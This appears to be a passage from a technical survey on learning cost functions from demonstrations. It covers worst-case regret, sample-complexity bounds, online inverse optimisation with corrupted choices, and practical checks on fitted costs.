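Worst-case methods are often criticised for giving up too much to guard against unlikely cost functions. In Huang and colleagues' example, if the first reward has a 90% chance of being the true one, the top route earns 97 on average, while the mixture that minimises worst-case regret earns 92.3. A learner should use probabilities when it has reliable ones, and can otherwise still narrow the set of possible cost functions.

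The declared suboptimality $\varepsilon$ controls this directly. If weighted averages of the two rewards are also possible, $\varepsilon=25$ allows all of them, and the learner takes the expert's top route a third of the time, with a worst-case regret of 6.7. With $\varepsilon=5$, the first reward must have at least half the weight. The learner then takes the top route two thirds of the time, and its worst-case regret falls to 3.3. On the menu with D and E, the coin toss has a worst-case regret of 1 if $w$ can range from 0 to 1, and 0.2 if $w$ must be between 0.4 and 0.6.

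ROIL-P, the pruned version of ROIL, applies the same idea without requiring a value for $\varepsilon$. Doko and colleagues draw weight vectors at random, calculate the expert's regret under each, and keep the 10% with the lowest regret. They then solve the linear programme with these vectors in place of the corners. Because regret is convex in the weights, the guarantee also covers every weighted average of the vectors they keep. On the 40-by-40 grid, pruning made ROIL less conservative and improved its performance significantly, especially with small datasets.

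Pruning relies on two assumptions that the basic method avoids. The first is that the expert's regret can be estimated from the recorded visit frequencies, which may be false when someone else chose the states. The second is that the expert is nearly optimal, as the experts in the grid world were. For the driver with $w=0.3$ who takes B, the weights from 0.4 to 0.6 give no regret and make up 20% of the full range. A rule that keeps 10% of the range would therefore discard the true weight, and it would have to keep 40% to include it.

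## How much data is needed and how to check the result

More demonstrations bring a learner closer to a benchmark, which differs between theorems. The benchmark can be the true optimum, the best cost or policy in a chosen class, or the expert's behaviour, including its mistakes. A convergence rate means little unless the benchmark is known, because a learner may converge quickly to undesirable behaviour.

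### Learning from a fixed set of demonstrations

If the expert never errs, the benchmark can be the true optimum. Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, assume an expert with $d$ unknown weights who always takes the single best action, in $T$ situations that come independently from the same source. Suppose the learner uses a convex criterion to pick one cost that fits all the demonstrations. With enough data, and with probability at least $1-p$, the chance that this cost rules out the expert's action in a new situation is at most

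$$\frac{2\,(d+\ln(1/p))}{T}.$$

With 20 weights, 1,000 demonstrations and $p=0.05$, this is 4.6%.

The bound comes from scenario optimisation, the theory of convex problems with random constraints. At most $d$ demonstrations determine the $d$ weights. If the cost is fitted to $T$ demonstrated situations and one new one, leaving out any situation that isn't among those $d$ doesn't change the weights, so the cost still explains the omitted situation. The new situation is as likely as any other to be among the $d$, so the probability that a cost fitted without it fails to explain it is at most $d/(T+1)$.

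A cost can be consistent with the expert's actions and still be useless. In an example from Fatemi and colleagues, an action consists of two settings between $-1$ and 1. The expert always sets the first to 1 and sets the second to 1 or $-1$ depending on the situation. A cost that depends only on the first setting fits every demonstration but gives a learner no basis for choosing the second. The incenter's margin excludes this cost. Using that margin, Fatemi and colleagues prove the same rate for the learner's actual action, provided the feasible set has an interior. They also prove that no learner can beat a rate of $d/T$ in general, and they leave noisy experts to future work.

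*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) doesn't require an optimal expert. It fits a linear cost using a convex version of the suboptimality loss that adds a bonus for randomness in the policy. With $n$ recorded trajectories, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's exceeds the lowest achievable with any cost in the class by an amount that shrinks as $1/n$. Earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning shrank as $1/\sqrt n$, so cutting the error to a tenth took a hundred times as much data instead of ten times as much.

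The faster rate comes from the curvature of the loss. Estimating the expert's average features from a finite sample introduces an error $e$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, which changes the slope of the loss by $e$. If the loss has curvature $h$, its minimum moves by about $e/h$. The true loss at the new minimum is higher than at the old one by about $e^2/(2h)$, which is of order $1/n$. If the dynamics are deterministic and some cost in the class describes the expert exactly, the excess divergence is about $d/(2n)$ for large $n$.

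Curvature also shows which weights the data can't determine. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two weight vectors produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ in a direction along which the loss is flat. For example, if all three routes had the same toll, changing the driver's weight on tolls would not change the loss.

Part of the divergence remains however large $n$ is if no cost in the class reproduces the expert. If some cost does, the learner converges to the expert's behaviour, including any habitual mistakes. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* extends the fast rate to a learner that must explore an unfamiliar environment. With $N$ expert trajectories and $K$ learner episodes, the gap shrinks as $1/N+1/K$, even if the expert randomises. This gap includes penalties on both the reward and the policy, so the result doesn't bound ordinary regret against the expert.

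*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees questions with one good answer each, such as mathematics problems with a solution, and must answer new questions about as well as the demonstrator would. The only assumption is that the true scoring rule belongs to a known finite set $\mathcal R$. To come within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's average score, the learner needs on the order of $\log|\mathcal R|/\epsilon$ examples if the demonstrator is optimal, and $\log|\mathcal R|/\epsilon^2$ in general.

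Here $\epsilon$ is the target accuracy, not the declared suboptimality $\varepsilon$ of earlier sections. At $\epsilon=0.01$, the logarithm is multiplied by 100 for an optimal demonstrator and by 10,000 in general. The change is gradual. If the demonstrator falls short of the best answers by $\Delta$ on average, the error after $m$ examples is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta\log|\mathcal R|}{m}}+\frac{\log|\mathcal R|}{m}.$$

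Maximum likelihood can fail on this problem. Suppose the true rule accepts 11 answers to a question, a rival rule accepts 10, and the only answer both accept is the one the demonstrator always gives. If the learner models the demonstrator as choosing evenly among correct answers, maximum likelihood selects the rival, because the observed answer has probability $1/10$ under the rival and $1/11$ under the true rule. The learner then answers correctly one time in ten, and more data increase the rival's likelihood advantage. Joshi and colleagues avoid this with a method close to Syed and Schapire's game, which is designed to score well without reproducing the demonstrator's distribution of answers.

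A learner may also be physically unable to do what the expert does. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* gives the example of a self-driving car that can't recognise hand gestures at a junction. The paper's bound on the gap between learner and expert includes a term that depends on how much improvement the learner's policy class rules out. This term grows in proportion to the length of the task, and more demonstrations or practice don't reduce it.

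### Recommending before seeing the expert's choice

In online inverse optimisation, the learner acts while it learns. In each round it sees a menu of actions, recommends one and then sees which one the expert chose. Its loss is the shortfall, which is the extra cost of its recommendation over the expert's choice, measured by the expert's own cost function. The learner never observes this loss. Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, compare the learner to a junior doctor who proposes a treatment for each patient and then watches the senior doctor decide. The benchmark is the expert, who is also optimal in the standard model.

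Suppose there are $d$ features, and the hidden weight vector and the feature vectors all have length at most 1. Then no learner can guarantee a total shortfall below $\sqrt d$. To prove this, let each hidden weight be $1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$, decided by a coin toss. In round $i$ the menu has two actions, which score 1 and $-1$ on feature $i$ and 0 on every other feature. Earlier rounds give no information about the weight on feature $i$, so the learner picks the wrong action half the time, and each mistake adds $2/\sqrt d$ to the shortfall. The average shortfall is therefore $1/\sqrt d$ per round, or $\sqrt d$ over $d$ rounds.

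Until recently, the regret bounds for efficient algorithms either grew with the number of rounds $T$, at best as $d\log T$, or were exponential in the number of features. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, September 2026) gives an efficient algorithm whose total regret stays below $21d$ however many rounds it runs. Cogentic, an AI system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, found the main result from a single prompt.

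The learner plans with an estimate $\hat\theta$ of the true weights $\theta^*$. Let $\delta$ be the features of its recommendation minus those of the expert's choice. The learner thought its own action was at least as cheap, and the expert's choice is at least as cheap in truth, so

$$\hat\theta\cdot\delta\le0\le\theta^*\cdot\delta.$$

The estimate should therefore move in the direction of $\delta$. With $v=\delta/\|\delta\|$, the update is

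$$H\leftarrow H+\frac{\tau}{s}\,vv^\top,\qquad \hat\theta\leftarrow\hat\theta+\alpha H^{-1}v,\qquad s=\sqrt{v^\top H^{-1}v},$$

where $s$ uses the old $H$, and $\alpha$ and $\tau$ are constants. The matrix $H$ starts as the identity and records how much the learner has explored each direction, so steps are long in new directions and short in familiar ones.

Dividing by $s$ keeps the total shortfall finite. The proof bounds this total by a constant plus a multiple of the sum of $s^2$. With one feature and no division, $H$ grows in proportion to $t$, so $s^2$ shrinks like $1/t$ and its sum grows like $\log T$. Dividing by $s$ makes $s^2$ shrink like $1/t^2$, so the sum converges.

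In October, Gupta and colleagues reduced the bound to $13\sqrt d$, which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. In the September algorithm, $H$ can only grow, so the algorithm has to take small steps. The new algorithm cancels an addition to $H$ once the estimate has moved far enough in that direction, which allows larger steps. For 100 features, the upper bound falls from about 2,100 to 130, and the lower bound is 10. An earlier randomised method also achieved a bound of order $\sqrt d$, but its running time had no polynomial bound.

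A finite total doesn't mean that the learner has found the true weights, since no data can distinguish between weights that lead to the same choices. It also doesn't limit how late a mistake can happen, since a menu that exposes a remaining error might first appear in the millionth round.

### Corrupted choices

The analysis by Cai and colleagues allows a suboptimal expert, as long as the expert's choice in every round is at least as good as the learner's recommendation under the expert's own cost. On the route menu, suppose the learner recommends C to the driver with $w=0.3$, who takes B. B costs this driver 0.5 more than C, so the condition fails. A suboptimal expert therefore misleads the algorithm exactly when the learner's recommendation is better than the expert's choice.

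If such failures add up to at most $C$, a version with smaller steps has a total shortfall of order $d+C$. If a driver makes the same mistake on every trip, $C$ can grow with the number of trips, which makes the guarantee useless.

The learner also needs an upper bound on $C$ in advance. The steps shrink so quickly that the estimate can move only a limited total distance. If corruption exceeds the bound, it can push the estimate so far away that uncorrupted answers never bring it back, and the learner then keeps incurring regret in every round.

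Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, give a method that does not require knowing the amount of corruption. It applies to a restricted family of menus, such as those where the expert chooses a fixed number of items from a list. On these menus, a choice is optimal exactly when no single swap would improve it, so an expert who takes items 1 and 2 but leaves 3 shows a preference for each of them over 3. If later choices imply that 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 1, the preferences form a cycle, which means at least one choice was wrong, and the learner restarts. With up to $C$ corrupted rounds, the learner's total shortfall is of order $(C+1)\,d\log d$. The method does not detect an expert who always overrates the same item, because that error never creates a cycle.

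### Bounding regret without knowing the cost

Someone about to deploy a learned policy wants to know how far it falls short of the true optimum, although the true cost is unknown. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an early practical method:

1. Assume a noisily rational expert and draw many reward functions in proportion to how well they explain the demonstrations.
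2. For each one, find the best policy and compute the regret of the policy under test against it.
3. Sort these regrets and report a high quantile, such as the 95th percentile, with an allowance for the finite number of draws.

With 1,000 draws sorted from smallest to largest, the 95th percentile is near the 950th value, and the 961st is a 95% upper confidence bound on it. Brown and Niekum fix the total size of the reward weights to set the scale of the regret.

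In tests on 200 random grid worlds with optimal demonstrations, the bound held in 98% of cases. It was too high by an average of 0.94 with one demonstration and 0.13 with nine. A bound derived from Syed and Schapire's theory gave 143 and 48, and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

The method also ranked three simulated driving policies correctly from one safe demonstration. A worst-case bound that compares only feature totals ranked the safe policy last, behind one that deliberately hit other cars, because the safe policy used different lanes from the demonstrator.

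The accuracy of the bound depends heavily on $\beta$, the number in the noisy-rationality formula that sets how much the observer trusts the demonstrator. When the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time, values from just above 1 up to 10 gave accurate bounds, but at 50 the bound was often too low. The bound is less reliable when the demonstrator repeats the same mistake. Suppose the driver with $w=0.3$ takes B on 100 trips and the observer sets $\beta=1$. The likelihood of the data is then about 200 billion times as high at $w=0.5$ as at the true value. B is optimal or close to it in nearly all the draws, so the reported regret is far below the true 0.5.

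### Choosing which questions to ask

If the bound is too high, the learner can request more demonstrations where they would help most. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), the learner aims for a policy whose regret against the true optimum is below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. It labels each of its actions as correct, approximately correct or wrong compared with each alternative, then requests a demonstration from the state expected to be most informative about these labels.

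Bajgar and colleagues prove a bound on the expected number of questions. Until the target is met, some state must have a substantial chance of a serious mistake, and watching the expert there yields a minimum amount of information. Dividing the initial uncertainty, which is finite, by this minimum gives the bound. The bound is extremely loose. With 100 states, four actions, $\gamma=0.9$, $\beta=4$ and both tolerances at 0.1, it is about 1.5 trillion questions. In an experiment on a 10-by-10 grid with $\beta=4$, a variant that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the same tolerances within 50 questions.

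Under an older rule, the learner asks about the states where the expert's action is hardest to predict. In one of the test worlds, the learner kept asking about a "jail" state forever, because every action there is equally good and the expert's behaviour stays unpredictable however much data the learner has. The method of Bajgar and colleagues learned an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs. However, it assumes a noisily rational expert with a known $\beta$, so well-chosen questions don't correct a systematic bias in the expert's behaviour.

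### A checking procedure

The theorems depend on assumptions about the expert, the features and the dynamics. An observer can test some of these assumptions on the fitted result, in the following order.

1. Fix the scale of the cost, exclude constant costs, and find the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which some cost fits all the demonstrations. An empty feasible set at a plausible $\varepsilon$ is a sign of failure. For one trip on A and one on C, for example, no cost fits until $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.5. The cause may be a mistake, a missing feature, a change in preferences or a wrong model of the dynamics.

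2. Compare the expert with a random policy under the fitted cost. If their totals are nearly equal, or if many actions tie in new situations, the cost is trivial or flat and explains little. For the loss with a randomness bonus, a near-zero eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives identifies the combination of features that the data leave undetermined.

3. Refit with $\varepsilon$ halved and doubled, and with features added or removed. The learner's decisions matter more here than the weights. For a driver on B, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 2 leaves B as the route with the smallest worst-case regret, but that regret rises from 0 to 2. If the chosen route changed as well, the observer's guess about $\varepsilon$ would be making the decision. If the observer records only minutes, B looks 2 worse than A, and adding hazard removes the whole discrepancy. Such a sharp drop suggests a missing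 feature, but enough extra features can explain any mistake, so the observer should confirm it on demonstrations kept out of the fit.

4. Compute the cautious policy again without any demonstrations. If the policy hedges in most states and its worst-case regret is hardly lower than without data, the set of possible costs is too wide. Hedging in one place for a clear reason is different. In an example from Brown and Niekum, one demonstration showed that red cells were worse than white ones but not by how much, and the cautious policy sensibly avoided red. When hedging is widespread, the learner can ask the expert about the states where the remaining costs disagree, or guard against a high quantile of regret instead of the absolute worst case.

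5. Change the dynamics and judge the behaviour by some measure other than the fitted cost. A good fit followed by poor behaviour is the warning sign. To find the cause, solve the forward problem for the fitted cost in the new environment. If the resulting policy also behaves badly, suspect the cost. If it behaves well, the learned policy is at fault, perhaps because the learner can't carry out what the expert does. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* describes a robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point but can't get there.

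### Failures that more demonstrations cannot reveal

The lane-keeping expert that overestimates future costs passes the first two checks on the original car, because a wrong cost fits its actions exactly. Holding out some demonstrations doesn't help, because they contain the same mistake, and neither does using several experts if they were all trained to make that mistake.

Demonstrations also can't determine a weight that never affects a choice. If every route has the same toll, a wrong weight on the toll does no harm until one road stops charging it. The error rates don't reveal this problem because they cover only new situations from the same source as the demonstrations. Similarly, an expert who never enters a dangerous state doesn't show how to get out of it.

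In these cases the observer needs a different kind of evidence, such as choices from a changed set of options, a measured outcome or the answer to a direct question. If the driver with $w=0.3$ always takes B, a thousand trips reveal no more about the mistake than one. Sending the driver along route C once and then asking which trip was better could reveal it.
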